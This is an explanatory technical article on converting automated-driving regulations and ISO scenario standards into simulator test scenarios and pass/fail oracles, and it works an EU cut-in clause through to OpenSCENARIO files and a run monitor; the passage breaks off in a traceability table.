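# Turning safety and resilience standards into executable scenarios for training and testing autonomous systems

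## What a standard asks for and what a test needs

A safety standard is a published set of requirements that a product or its maker must meet. Regulations and binding procedures have much the same form, though breaking them has legal or disciplinary consequences. Engineers, auditors and approval authorities read these documents and argue over what a clause means in a given case.

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a robot or a software agent, acts without a person directing each step. Its developers can run it thousands of times in a simulator to see how it behaves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, requires them to "maintain appropriate distances from other road users". A simulator cannot run that requirement as written, because it needs a road, positions, speeds, a beginning and an end,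 and a program that checks afterwards whether the distances were appropriate.

Engineers supply these things by writing scenarios. ISO 34501, a vocabulary for automated-driving tests from the International Organization for Standardization, defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, usually including the vehicle under test and its interactions while driving (ISO, 2022). In one of its examples, a pedestrian starts to cross the street while a car approaches at a set speed. The car should slow to a stop and wait until the pedestrian has reached the other side.

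Lee Barford, of the test-equipment company Keysight Technologies, argued at a 2024 seminar that industry needs standards for resilience, and that engineers should be able to turn them into scenarios for "training, fine-tuning, functional tests, and conformance tests". *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* (Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, 2024) includes a summary of the talk, which describes what future standards should allow but gives no method for turning standards into scenarios. Most of the practical work concerns road vehicles, whose regulations already contain traffic situations with numerical values.

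### Standards for processes, scenarios and behaviour

Some of the best-known safety standards govern how a manufacturer works. ISO 26262 concerns functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers who follow it describe the system, list the hazards that a malfunction could cause, and rate each one by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how well people could control it. The part on this early phase, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), sets requirements for the product and the development process but does not cover nominal performance, so a car could meet ISO 26262 in full and still drive badly when every component is working.

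ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality, which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a system's specification or limits in its performance. *Resilience-By-Design* (Mpidi Bita, Hovemann and Dumitrescu, 2025) gives the example of a Tesla crash in which the radar failed to detect a crossing trailer and the camera did not identify the trailer's white surface as an obstacle. An auditor can check from documents whether a manufacturer did the work that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 call for, but a simulation can't be run until that work has produced requirements for a particular vehicle, such as a minimum following distance in metres.

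A newer family of ISO standards, 34501 to 34505, organises the scenarios themselves. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) sets out a sequence for motorway driving in which engineers state what the tests should show, map the situations the vehicle can meet, look for factors that raise the risk, choose concrete scenarios, run them and evaluate the results. ISO 34504 supplies categories and tags for sorting scenarios. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) explains how to turn a scenario into a test case with an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and expected results. These standards help engineers organise their tests, but engineers have to take the criteria for acceptable behaviour from elsewhere, often from a regulation.

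European Regulation 2022/1426 describes acceptable behaviour for an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists a United Nations counterpart that governments adopted in June 2026. A tester can immediately use some of the clauses in the European regulation's annex of performance requirements, but no test run can show whether a system meets others.

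| Requirement in the annex | Kind of clause | Route to a test |
|---|---|---|
| Keep combined horizontal acceleration within 2.4 m/s² when occupants stand or ride unrestrained | Measurable limit | Record the acceleration and compare |
| Bring the vehicle to a safe stop after a failure that prevents the ADS from driving | Response to a failure | Choose a failure, cause it, watch the response |
| Adapt to surrounding traffic "in an appropriate safety oriented way" | Open-ended duty | Agree on measurable terms first |
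| Have processes to manage safety over the system's lifetime | Process duty | None; an auditor examines the processes |

Even the acceleration limit applies only where there are no specific traffic rules, and the Commission accepts that an emergency may justify exceeding it. Testers therefore have to sort clauses one by one, whatever kind of document they come from.

DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), a method paper from the French transport ministry, makes a related distinction among traffic rules. The rule to stop at a stop sign is binary, because a car either stops or doesn't. The rule for merging from a road without priority is "fuzzy", because it leaves the acceptable gap and timing to judgement. DGITM concludes that scenarios are most useful for the fuzzy rules, though it bases this on an expert seminar and not on test results. The difficulty is that compliance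 with these rules is also the hardest for a program to judge.

### Resilience beside safety and security

Resilience is the ability of a system to keep or regain its required function when disturbances or faults occur. Safety concerns unreasonable risk of harm, and cybersecurity concerns protection against attack. A delivery robot that stops permanently when one sensor fails may be safe, but it is not resilient because it never resumes its function. Burton and colleagues note that some autonomous systems must remain operational to stay safe, and in those cases safety and resilience coincide.

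Mpidi Bita and colleagues tried to extract a definition of resilience for cars from existing standards. They searched ISO's online terminology platform, found 70 entries for "resilience" and judged nine relevant. Three ideas recurred: withstanding a disruption, moving in a controlled way to limited operation, and restoring function afterwards. From these they define resilience as the ability to maintain "intended functionality and availability despite unexpected disruptive events", which include attacks, internal failures, communication problems, false data and changes in the environment.

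A demonstration by Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek illustrates how resilience differs from security. They took remote control of a Jeep's braking and steering through its infotainment system. Security engineering tries to fix such a vulnerability before anyone exploits it. A resilient car would also detect the intrusion, isolate the infotainment system, keep driving safely, and switch the system back on once the danger had passed.

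The same paper, a conceptual study based on a search of terms, found that the car industry has ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for safety and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity, but no dedicated framework for resilience. Requirements that amount to resilience do exist under other names.

Resilience requirements for automated driving systems (ADS) are spread across several regulations, so a tester has to gather them. Regulation 2022/1426 requires a safe response to faults that leave the ADS largely able to drive, and a "minimal risk manoeuvre", a controlled stop, when a failure prevents driving. After that stop, the vehicle may move off only once self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. A separate United Nations regulation covers protection against unauthorised access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment on automated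 valet parking, lets a vehicle that only seems to have left its permitted area, because of a passing positioning error, carry on once it has confirmed where it is. None of these clauses sets a time limit for restoring function, so a tester who wants to measure resilience also has to choose a measure.

### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Safety experts need to discuss dangerous situations in ordinary language, but a simulator needs exact values in a fixed format. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) concluded in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* that no single description could serve both. They proposed three levels of description, which they illustrated with a car following a truck.

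The functional scenario describes the situation in words. For example, a car follows a truck through a curve in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway. Engineers can understand this description, question it and vary it by changing terms, such as replacing "curve" with "straight".

The logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. "Two-lane motorway" becomes a lane width, "curve" becomes a radius, and the vehicles become positions along the lane. The engineer may add how often each value occurs in real traffic, and may link parameters, since lane width tends to vary with curve radius. The word "follows" becomes the condition x_truck > x_car, which means the truck is further along the lane than the car. This condition loses part of the word's meaning, because a truck two kilometres ahead also satisfies it. The ranges or a further condition have to exclude that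 case. Menzel and colleagues describe their parameter set as a reduced one.

In the concrete scenario, every parameter has one value, such as a lane width of 3.75 metres, a radius of 900 metres, the car at 100 metres and the truck at 150. A simulator or test track can run a scenario only at this level. One logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones. ISO later placed a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and the logical. FAME's *Abstract scenario* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, describes it as formalised and declarative, with terms drawn from an ontology, a fixed scheme of concepts and relations.

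To serve as a test, a concrete scenario also needs a rule or program that decides whether a run passed. Software testers call this an oracle; ISO uses the terms "expected results" and "pass/fail criteria". The oracle checks the trace, which is the recorded sequence of states from the run. For the pedestrian who crosses the street, one oracle might check only that the car never touches the pedestrian, while another might also require a full stop. A car that slows, steers round the pedestrian and drives on would pass the first oracle and fail the second on the same trace.

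Regulators often don't specify how to judge whether a system has passed a test. DGITM observes that Regulation 2022/1426 requires a safe response to critical scenarios without describing the expected behaviour or the pass-fail criteria. This is broadly right, although the regulation gives numbers for a few manoeuvres. The 2026 amendment leaves the approval authority to set the criteria for valet parking.

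There are also objectives that no oracle can check from a single run. ISO distinguishes objectives that compare the ADS with a reference driver model (a simple model of a competent and careful human driver) from objectives that limit how often something bad may happen. The Commission's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation is a frequency limit, equivalent to one death in ten million hours, or more than a thousand years of continuous driving.

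### Operating conditions and the three scenario classes

A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work, such as road type, weather, light and time of day. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer sets the ODD, and scenarios must follow from it. A shuttle that operates only on a fenced site, for example, needs no motorway test. The boundary of the ODD also needs testing, because the ADS has to detect when the ODD conditions are no longer met and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

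Within this domain, the European Commission defines three classes of scenario. Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable situations with non-critical interactions, in which the ADS operates normally. Critical scenarios involve edge cases or "operational insufficiencies" that lead to emergency operation. They include not only traffic conditions but also heavy rain, low sun that dazzles a camera, human factors and poor connectivity. Failure scenarios involve the breakdown of an ADS or vehicle component, and may lead to normal or emergency operation depending on whether the minimum level of safety remains. The 2026 amendment changed other definitions but not these.

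The word "critical" means different things in different documents. For ISO, a critical scenario is any scenario with at least one factor that raises the probability or severity of harm. Moderate rain could make a scenario critical under this definition, but if the ADS continues in normal operation, the Commission would class the same scenario as nominal. A team that imports scenarios from a catalogue has to check which definition of "critical" it uses.

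To write a failure scenario, an engineer also has to know what is inside the system and what can break. The valet-parking tests, for example, include cutting the wireless link to the car park's equipment and interrupting the data connection of a sensor that watches the vehicle's path. ISO 34502, by contrast, starts from the traffic situation and deliberately neglects random hardware faults, so an engineer can reuse its results for different vehicles.

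### The steps of conversion

The steps from a clause to a test verdict follow a fairly settled order, though authors divide the work differently. The regulation's clause on pedestrians in urban and rural driving can serve as an example.

1. Select a clause about behaviour. This one obliges the ADS to avoid a collision, at speeds up to 60 km/h, with an unobstructed pedestrian whose sideways speed is at most 5 km/h.

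2. Find when it applies. If something hides the pedestrian from view, a neighbouring clause requires only that the ADS cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. If the pedestrian moves faster than 5 km/h and the ADS can no longer avoid the collision, it may switch to reducing the harm, provided that the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. A test that places a parked van in front of the pedestrian and then demands no contact would fail vehicles for something that the regulation does not require.

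3. Fix the measurable terms. "Collision" can mean contact between the outlines of the car and the person. "Unobstructed" is harder, because the clause does not state how much of the body must be visible, or for how long. The rule on vehicles that cut in does set a minimum visibility time. For pedestrians the Commission allows testers to take guidance from the scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme. Whoever makes the choice should record it, since another team could reasonably choose differently.

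4. Formalise the clause, which means rewriting it in a language with exact meaning. In a simple version, if the car's speed is at most 60 km/h, the pedestrian's at most 5 km/h and the view clear when the pedestrian steps out, then the distance d(t) between them must stay above zero at every later moment t of the crossing. Signal temporal logic is one formal language for such statements. The exercise exposes questions that the prose conceals. If the 60 km/h condition had to hold throughout, a car could escape the rule by speeding up.

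5. Generate the scenarios, from functional to logical to concrete. Menzel and colleagues mention three ways of picking values: take one representative from each group of similar cases, test at the boundaries (here 60 and 5 km/h), or combine values systematically. They add that these techniques still lack a way to determine meaningful coverage, that is, how much of the space a test suite has really exercised.

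6. Run them. Simulators suit large numbers of runs and situations too dangerous to stage. Tracks suit certification tests and questions about real sensors and vehicle dynamics, while public roads show the real system but give the tester little control over conditions.

7. Judge the result. ISO has testers first compare the executed test with the specified one, and in simulation also check that the run was physically valid. If the dummy pedestrian set off two seconds late, the run gives no verdict on the clause, however well the car behaved. After that check the oracle can decide.

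8. Keep the link from the verdict back through the scenario and the formula to the clause. The 2026 amendment shows the value of this. For valet parking it replaced the pedestrian clause with a duty to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in the vehicle's direction of driving, with no 60 or 5 km/h limit. A team with intact links can find every parking test that relied on the old limits.

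Completing these steps for every listed scenario would still not demonstrate safety. DGITM warns against treating an official list as proof of safety, because that would shift responsibility for choosing the right scenarios from the manufacturer to the regulator. It proposes that regulators name broad families of situations and that manufacturers justify the most severe cases within each, reasoning that a system that copes with the extremes will cope with everything milder. This holds only where difficulty rises steadily with the parameters. A car that brakes correctly for a distant pedestrian at 60 km/h could still miss one close to the bumper at 10 km/h, outside the camera's field of view.

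### Training, fine-tuning and conformance testing

Training adjusts a system's internal parameters over many examples, so it needs many varied scenarios, including events that ordinary driving data seldom contains. Barford proposes emulation, in which equipment feeds the sensors realistic physical signals and updates the simulated surroundings as the system acts. Developers can then produce dangerous or rare situations on demand. A graded score is usually more useful for training than a pass or fail because it shows whether a near miss improved on the last attempt.

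Fine-tuning continues the training of a capable system on a smaller, chosen set of scenarios, often to correct particular faults. These scenarios come mostly from clauses the system has broken. Developers also include ordinary situations, because a car trained only on pedestrians who step into the road may learn to brake for every person on the pavement.

Conformance testing evaluates a system whose parameters stay fixed. Its scenarios have to represent the clause fairly, run the same way each time and be traceable to the text. They should also be new to the system, since a car trained on the test runs may have learned their speeds and starting points without learning the rule. DGITM suggests drawing concrete values at random from a known family, which gives some protection because developers who prepare for the family still can't know which values will be drawn.

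New scenarios do not protect against a faulty oracle. If the same formula determines both the training score and the test result, and its author forgot an exception, the system learns to satisfy the mistaken formula and then passes the test. People are likely to notice the mistake only if they check the formula against the clause in the standard or compare its results with those of a second oracle written by a different team.

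## One regulation clause carried through to a running test

A cut-in occurs when a vehicle moves from a neighbouring lane into the gap in front of another. If the vehicle cutting in is slower, the one behind has to brake. Whether it can brake in time depends on the gap, the difference in speed and how early it could detect the other vehicle. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers cut-ins in point 1.4.2 of Annex III, Part 1. Testers can use the formula there to calculate which collisions an automated driving system (ADS) has to avoid.

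The current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026, but the clause still has its 2022 wording. In Part 1, the 2026 amendment replaced only a drawing of the distances that vehicles should keep at junctions. For automated valet parking, the amendment replaces both this clause and the one on pedestrians with a stricter duty, so the formula does not apply to a car that is parking itself.

### The duty and its conditions

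The clause relies on time to collision (TTC), which the European Commission defines as the time until a collision if the speeds do not change. When one vehicle follows another, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed. If the automated vehicle travels at 80 km/h and a car 20 metres ahead travels at 40 km/h, the closing speed is 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, and the TTC is 1.8 seconds.

Testers take the TTC at the moment when the other vehicle or cyclist has come more than 30 centimetres into the automated vehicle's lane. The ADS must avoid a collision if

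TTC ≥ v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, β is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, ρ is the delay before emergency braking begins, and τ is the time the brakes then need to reach β. For a vehicle with seated and belted passengers, the clause sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds.

The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the cut-in. It applies "independently of environmental conditions".

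A collision below the threshold is not automatically acceptable, because the manufacturer must justify any switch from avoiding a collision to reducing harm, as in the pedestrian clause. An oracle for this clause therefore needs more outcomes than pass and fail.

### Deriving the threshold from braking distance

If the other vehicle keeps a constant speed, the formula follows from the distance the automated vehicle gains on it before their speeds match.

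1. During the delay ρ, the automated vehicle has not begun to brake, so the gap shrinks by vρ.

2. While the braking force builds up over τ, the vehicle loses about as much speed as if it had waited for half that time and then braked fully. The waiting costs another vτ/2.

3. At full braking, the closing speed falls from v to zero at the rate β. The gap shrinks by v²/(2β), the usual expression for braking distance.

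The vehicle avoids a collision if the gap is at least the sum, v²/(2β) + vρ + vτ/2. Dividing this distance by v gives the TTC formula in the clause. The shortcut in step 2 slightly overestimates the required distance. If the deceleration rises linearly, the exact distance is shorter by βτ²/24, about two centimetres with the values for belted passengers.

At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the terms are 0.93, 0.10 and 0.15 seconds. The threshold is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 13 metres.

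| Closing speed | Threshold, belted passengers | Gap | Threshold, standing or unbelted passengers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 1.3 m | 0.74 s | 2.1 m |
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 4.0 m | 1.32 s | 7.3 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 13.1 m | 2.47 s | 27.5 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27.3 m | 3.63 s | 60.5 m |

For standing passengers, β falls to 2.4 m/s² because harder braking could throw them to the floor. This raises the thresholds, which makes the requirement more lenient. If a car cuts in 20 metres ahead at a closing speed of 40 km/h, the formula requires a vehicle with belted passengers to avoid it, but not a shuttle with standing passengers. The same shuttle may carry standing passengers on one trip and only belted ones on the next, so the test record has to state which condition applied.

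The clause is inconsistent about cyclists who cut in ahead of such a shuttle. Its list of values sets β at 6 m/s² for scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists, even when passengers are standing, but its table has only one column for these vehicles, calculated with 2.4 m/s². At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the threshold is 0.62 seconds using the list and 1.32 seconds using the table. A test oracle based on the table would therefore pass a shuttle in some collisions where it should fail according to the list.

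An earlier draft helps explain the mismatch. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021) used 2.4 m/s² for every scenario with standing passengers, and its table matched that value. The Commission later added the higher value for pedestrians and cyclists but left the table unchanged.

The formula covers only braking, but a vehicle can sometimes steer out of the way. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) added an evasive lane change to one of the reference driver models for UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping. The new model set a more demanding benchmark, especially for rear-end collisions with a large speed difference. Speed matters because moving two metres sideways with a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² takes one second at any closing speed, whereas the braking threshold for belted passengers rises from 0.48 seconds at 10 km/h to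 1.64 seconds at 60 km/h. If the next lane is empty, a vehicle that can steer may therefore avoid fast cut-ins that the EU formula does not require it to avoid.

### Choices the clause leaves to the tester

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published guidance on the regulation, but none of it explains this clause. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) has the sentence "No guidance included in this document" under the heading for the minimum set of traffic scenarios. The second addendum, published under the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), has almost the same sentence there. Anyone running the clause as a test therefore has to settle several questions without official help.

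Tyre friction limits a vehicle's deceleration to the friction coefficient between tyre and road times the acceleration of gravity. Braking at 6 m/s² therefore needs a coefficient of at least 6/9.81, or about 0.61. Dry asphalt usually provides this, but packed snow does not. With a coefficient of 0.3, a vehicle can brake at no more than 2.9 m/s², and when closing at 40 km/h it needs a gap of about 24 metres instead of 13. If "independently of environmental conditions" includes the state of the road, no vehicle could meet the threshold on snow by braking.

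Reading the phrase as covering only light and weather that affect the sensors would make the clause workable, but the neighbouring rule on turning and crossing counts against this reading. That rule applies in "dry and proper road pavement conditions", so the drafters wrote a limit on road conditions where they wanted one.

A manufacturer has two safer options. It can exclude slippery roads from the operational design domain (ODD), since the listed scenarios apply only where they are relevant to the ODD. Or it can depart from the listed values if it documents its assumptions, demonstrates that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk and supports this with data from vehicles in service.

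**The start of the cut-in.** The clause does not specify which edge of the lane marking the 30 centimetres are measured from, or which part of the intruding vehicle counts. *Test Scenarios*, by Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, measures from the outer edge of the marking. UN Regulation 157, in the copy published by the legal database Lexploria, uses the tyre of the intruding vehicle. The choice of edge affects the result. A car moving sideways at 1 m/s takes 0.15 seconds to cross a marking 15 centimetres wide. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by 1.7 metres in that time, more than a tenth of the threshold distance.

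The EU clause requires the road user to have been visible for 0.72 seconds, whereas the UN rule requires the *lateral movement* to have been visible for that long. A car that has driven in plain view for ten seconds and then swerves across within half a second meets only the EU condition, so under the EU wording the ADS has to avoid it if the TTC is high enough.

**The other vehicle's speed after the cut-in.** The UN rule applies only when the vehicle cutting in keeps its speed. The EU clause has no such condition, and the regulation's list of tests includes vehicles that slow down while cutting in. If the other car is travelling at 40 km/h and starts to brake gently, at 2 m/s², as it crosses the line, an automated vehicle at 80 km/h needs a gap of almost 20 metres to avoid a collision, but the formula requires it to avoid one from 13 metres. A tester can apply the clause as written and fail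 the vehicle, or treat the formula as a rule for constant speeds and judge braking cut-ins separately.

Some of these problems were apparent in 2021, when industry groups and national authorities commented on the draft. CITA, an association of vehicle inspection organisations, noted that a value seemed to come from the UN lane-keeping rule and asked whether it suited every ADS and every ODD. The reply was "to be checked". The shuttle maker Navya asked whether the table, which ends at 60 km/h, meant that automated vehicles could go no faster. The table sets no such limit, because the speeds it lists are closing speeds, given as examples. The original UN rule limited lane-keeping systems to 60 km/h, which may explain the last row.

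CITA also asked the drafters to mention pedestrians, so the opening sentence of the clause covers those who may start to cross the street. However, a later sentence restricts the formula to road users who cut in. Crossing pedestrians have their own clause, so a cut-in test can reasonably leave them out.

### From the clause to a logical scenario

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a driverless car with belted passengers. Its ODD includes straight, dry roads with two lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 90 km/h. In the functional scenario, the ADS drives in one lane, and a slower vehicle from the next lane cuts in ahead. The engineer then chooses parameters and their ranges for the logical scenario.

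| Parameter | Range in this example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated vehicle | 70–90 km/h | Normal speeds in the ODD |
| Closing speed | 10–60 km/h | Range of the clause's table |
| TTC at the 30 cm line, divided by the threshold | 0.5–1.5 | Cases on both sides of the duty |
| Sideways speed of the other vehicle | 0.5–2.0 m/s | Slow drifts and sudden swerves |
| Acceleration of the other vehicle | −2 to +1 m/s² | The regulation asks for constant and changing speeds |
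| Type of vehicle cutting in | Car, motorcycle or bicycle | The regulation's test list |
| Friction coefficient | 0.7–0.9 | Dry road |

Some combinations of parameter values make no sense, so the engineer has to link the parameters. If the automated vehicle is travelling at 80 km/h and closing on another vehicle at 10 km/h, the other vehicle is moving at 70 km/h, which is too fast for a bicycle.

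The third row contains a ratio because the threshold gap varies with closing speed, from 1.3 metres at 10 km/h to 27 metres at 60 km/h. If the engineer sampled gaps evenly between 0 and 50 metres, almost every slow case would be easy. Sampling the ratio splits the tests equally between the two sides of the threshold at every speed.

Scenario databases help engineers choose realistic parameter ranges. Puetz describes one from the German research project PEGASUS, whose steps run from collecting and storing traffic data to extracting parameters and deriving test specifications. In *The ConScenD Dataset*, Tenbrock, König and colleagues (2021) used highD, a collection of motorway recordings, to extract concrete scenarios that match those in UN Regulation 157. An engineer could replace the table's guess of 0.5–2.0 m/s with the range of sideways speeds found in such recordings.

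Under the regulation, the ranges for critical scenarios should cover everything reasonably foreseeable, not just the values recorded in existing databases. An engineer who finds no swerve faster than 1.5 m/s in the data may still need to include one.

### Concrete cases on both sides of the threshold

A simulator needs the gap at the start of the lane change, but the clause concerns the gap when the other car is 30 centimetres over the line. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres between its side and the lane boundary. To intrude by 30 centimetres, it must move 1.1 metres sideways, which takes 1.1 seconds at 1 m/s. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by 12.2 metres in that time. The engineer adds this distance to the gap the test requires to get the starting gap.

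In all the following cases, the automated vehicle travels at 80 km/h and a car cuts in at a constant 40 km/h, with a sideways speed of 1 m/s. The threshold is 1.18 seconds.

| Gap at start of lane change | Gap at the 30 cm line | TTC | Special condition | If the vehicles collide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.2 m | 14 m | 1.26 s | None | Fail |
| 24.2 m | 12 m | 1.08 s | None | Outside the formula; examine the attempt to reduce harm |
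| 19.2 m | 7 m | 0.63 s | None | Outside the formula; examine the attempt to reduce harm |
| 26.2 m | 14 m | 1.26 s | A lorry hides the car until 0.5 s before the 30 cm line | Outside the formula |
| 26.2 m | 14 m | 1.26 s | Friction coefficient of 0.3 | Depends on the reading of "environmental conditions" |

The regulation requires tests of both avoidable and unavoidable collisions. At a gap of 12 metres, whether a collision is avoidable depends on the vehicle's braking. A vehicle that brakes exactly as specified in the formula would hit the other car at a relative speed of about 13 km/h, while one with better brakes, capable of 8 m/s², would avoid it with 1.5 metres to spare. A run without a collision at this distance therefore does not indicate a simulator error.

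Alms, Coueraud and Wagner (2024) used similar parameters when they reproduced part of UN Regulation 157 in simulation. They varied the sideways speed and the initial gap, and fixed the sideways distance between the vehicles at 1.6 metres. In one of their cases, a car at 30 km/h begins to cut in 19 metres ahead, moving sideways at 1 m/s. If the automated vehicle were driving at 60 km/h and the lane boundary lay midway between the two cars, the gap would be 9.8 metres and the TTC 1.18 seconds when the car was 30 centimetres past the boundary. This TTC is above the EU threshold of 0.94 seconds for this closing speed, so the ADS would have to avoid the car.

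A program called a parameter sampler picks the values for larger test suites. It can work through a grid, where six closing speeds, five TTC ratios, four sideways speeds, three vehicle types and three patterns of acceleration give 1,080 combinations, minus the impossible ones. It can also search for the vehicle's limit. If the vehicle avoids a collision at 14 metres but not at 10, the sampler tries 12, then 11 or 13, and continues until it finds the limit. The engineer can compare that limit with the legal threshold.

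Under the regulation, the approval authority defines combinations of test parameters after the manufacturer has declared the limits of the system. In practice, according to the addendum by Ciuffo and colleagues, the manufacturer carries out most of the tests, while the authority agrees on the parameters and selects the tests that it will witness or conduct. Simulation alone is not enough for cut-ins, because they are on the list of tests that the authority must see on a track.

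### Writing the road and the events

To run a case, the engineer needs one file that describes the road and another that describes the events. OpenDRIVE is a common format for the road file, developed by ASAM, an association that sets technical standards for the car industry. In this example, the road file describes a straight road with two 3.5-metre lanes. It should also give the width and position of the lane marking, because the 30-centimetre measurement depends on them.

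The events can go into OpenSCENARIO XML, another ASAM format. Each file has a storyboard, which contains stories made up of acts and manoeuvres. When a condition becomes true, it triggers an event, which causes an action. In the cut-in file, the condition is that the gap has fallen to 26.2 metres, and the action is a lane change at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. A trigger based on the gap is more reliable than one based on time, because the gap will still be right if the automated vehicle reaches its test speed a little late. The file also refers to the road file and declares the speeds and the gap as parameters, so the sampler can change them without editing the storyboard.

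OpenSCENARIO DSL is a separate language for describing scenarios more abstractly. The engineer can state that a car cuts in from the left within certain ranges and leave the exact values to a tool. The sample code in ASAM's *Annex A* reads almost like English, with lines such as "speed(speed: 80kph)". One sample is inspired by the lane-keeping test in UN Regulation 157 but, according to a comment in the code, does not represent the actual regulatory scenario.

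The similar names have caused confusion. ASAM's *Backward compatibility* explains that the XML format was formerly version 1 of OpenSCENARIO and the DSL was version 2, but they are now separate, incompatible standards. ASAM does not directly support conversion between them, but it lists generating concrete XML files from abstract DSL descriptions as a use for keeping the two aligned. A team could write the logical scenario once in the DSL and have a tool produce an XML file for each of the 1,080 combinations.

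Scenic, a programming language from academic research, is an alternative. The user specifies probability distributions for positions, speeds and behaviour, and the software draws concrete scenes from them, so one program can serve as both the scenario file and the sampler. This suits an engineer who knows how often each sideways speed occurs in traffic, while OpenSCENARIO XML is more convenient for exchanging one exact case with an authority.

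Engineers can start from existing scenario files, and language models can draft new ones. BMW's *OSC ALKS scenarios* is a free set of files for the tests in UN Regulation 157. BMW wrote 15 concrete scenarios in OpenSCENARIO and OpenDRIVE and gave each a variation file, which turns it into a logical scenario by specifying parameter ranges. Users need another tool to generate the individual cases. BMW published the files partly to reach a common interpretation with its partners, since the regulation "leaves room for interpretation". BMW states that only the legal text is authoritative.

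### Running the cases in a simulator

A standard format doesn't guarantee that a simulator can run the file. BMW tested its scenarios in three open-source programs. The basic player esmini supported version 1.1 of OpenSCENARIO, but the traffic simulator openPASS and the driving simulator CARLA needed files in version 1.0. OpenPASS could run seven of the 15 scenarios and CARLA could run four. The cut-in scenarios, numbered 4.4 in the UN rule, are not among them. These versions of the software are old, but the format has also changed, and ASAM (2024) published version 1.3.1 of the XML standard in November 2024. A team should check which version and which actions its simulator supports before writing hundreds of files.

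Small differences between simulators can change a verdict. In openPASS, a driver model controls the surrounding vehicles, and BMW warns that their speeds may differ slightly from those in the scenario. If the car cutting in travels at 37 km/h instead of 40, the closing speed rises to 43 km/h, which raises the threshold to 1.25 seconds. A gap of 14 metres then gives a TTC of only 1.17 seconds, so the duty no longer applies to a case the engineer designed to fall under it.

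The engineer also has to connect the ADS to the simulator and switch it on. In BMW's files, an action activates the controller inside the simulator, but an external ADS needs its manufacturer's activation signal at the same moment. If the signal doesn't arrive, the vehicle may continue without braking, and an oracle that checks only for collisions would record a failure of the ADS.

BMW's scenarios concentrate on planning, the part of the software that decides how to move. They contain no rain or glare, though users can add such conditions. If the simulator passes exact positions straight to the planner, the ADS registers the other car with no detection delay. Such a run can show whether the ADS brakes early and hard enough, but not whether its cameras would have detected the car within 0.72 seconds. Testing that requires a simulator with realistic sensor models, and evidence that those models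 behave like the real sensors.

### Judging the run

A program called a monitor applies the oracle to the trace. For the cut-in clause, it can work in this order:

1. Check that the run was valid. The ADS must have been active, and the other vehicle must have made the planned manoeuvre within a set tolerance.

2. Find the moment when the other vehicle's tyre passes the 30-centimetre line. If the simulator saves the positions only every 0.1 seconds, the first sample past the line may come almost 0.1 seconds late, when the gap has shrunk by another metre. The monitor should interpolate between samples.

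3. Calculate the closing speed, the TTC and the threshold at that moment, using the value of β for the passengers on board.

4. Check that the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

5. Look for contact between the outlines of the vehicles during the rest of the manoeuvre.

If the TTC is at or above the threshold and the visibility condition holds, the run passes if there is no contact and fails otherwise. If either condition is not met, the monitor reports that the formula does not apply and sends any collision for a separate assessment of the effort to reduce harm. An invalid run gets no verdict. An engineer could also express the rule in signal temporal logic, which would let the monitor return a margin with the verdict.

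The measured TTC depends partly on what the ADS does. The case with a planned gap of 12 metres should lie outside the formula. But suppose the ADS detects the other car drifting towards the line and brakes at 2 m/s² for the last 0.6 seconds before the intrusion. The closing speed falls to 35.7 km/h and the gap grows to almost 12.4 metres. The TTC is now 1.25 seconds against a threshold of 1.08, so the duty applies. This does no harm, because the early braking also makes the collision easier to avoid.

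The reverse is more troubling, because an ADS that speeds up when the other car begins to move over lowers the TTC and may escape the duty through its own bad driving. The monitor should therefore also calculate the TTC that would have resulted if the ADS had kept its speed. If that value is above the threshold and the measured one is below it, an engineer should examine the run.

Some tools place the pass/fail criteria inside the scenario. *OpenSCENARIO Support* explains that users of scenario_runner, a program for running scenarios in CARLA, can write these criteria as stop triggers, the conditions that end a run. This is convenient for a simple check such as contact, but a separate monitor is better for the cut-in clause because the engineer can apply several readings of the clause to the same trace. The team then only needs to discuss with the authority the runs where the verdict depends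 on which edge of the marking counts.

### Tying the verdict to the clause and the software

A verdict is useful later only if someone can find out what exactly the team tested. For the first case above, a record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | Regulation 2022/1426, Annex III, Part 1, point 1.4.2, consolidated text of 24 March 2026 |
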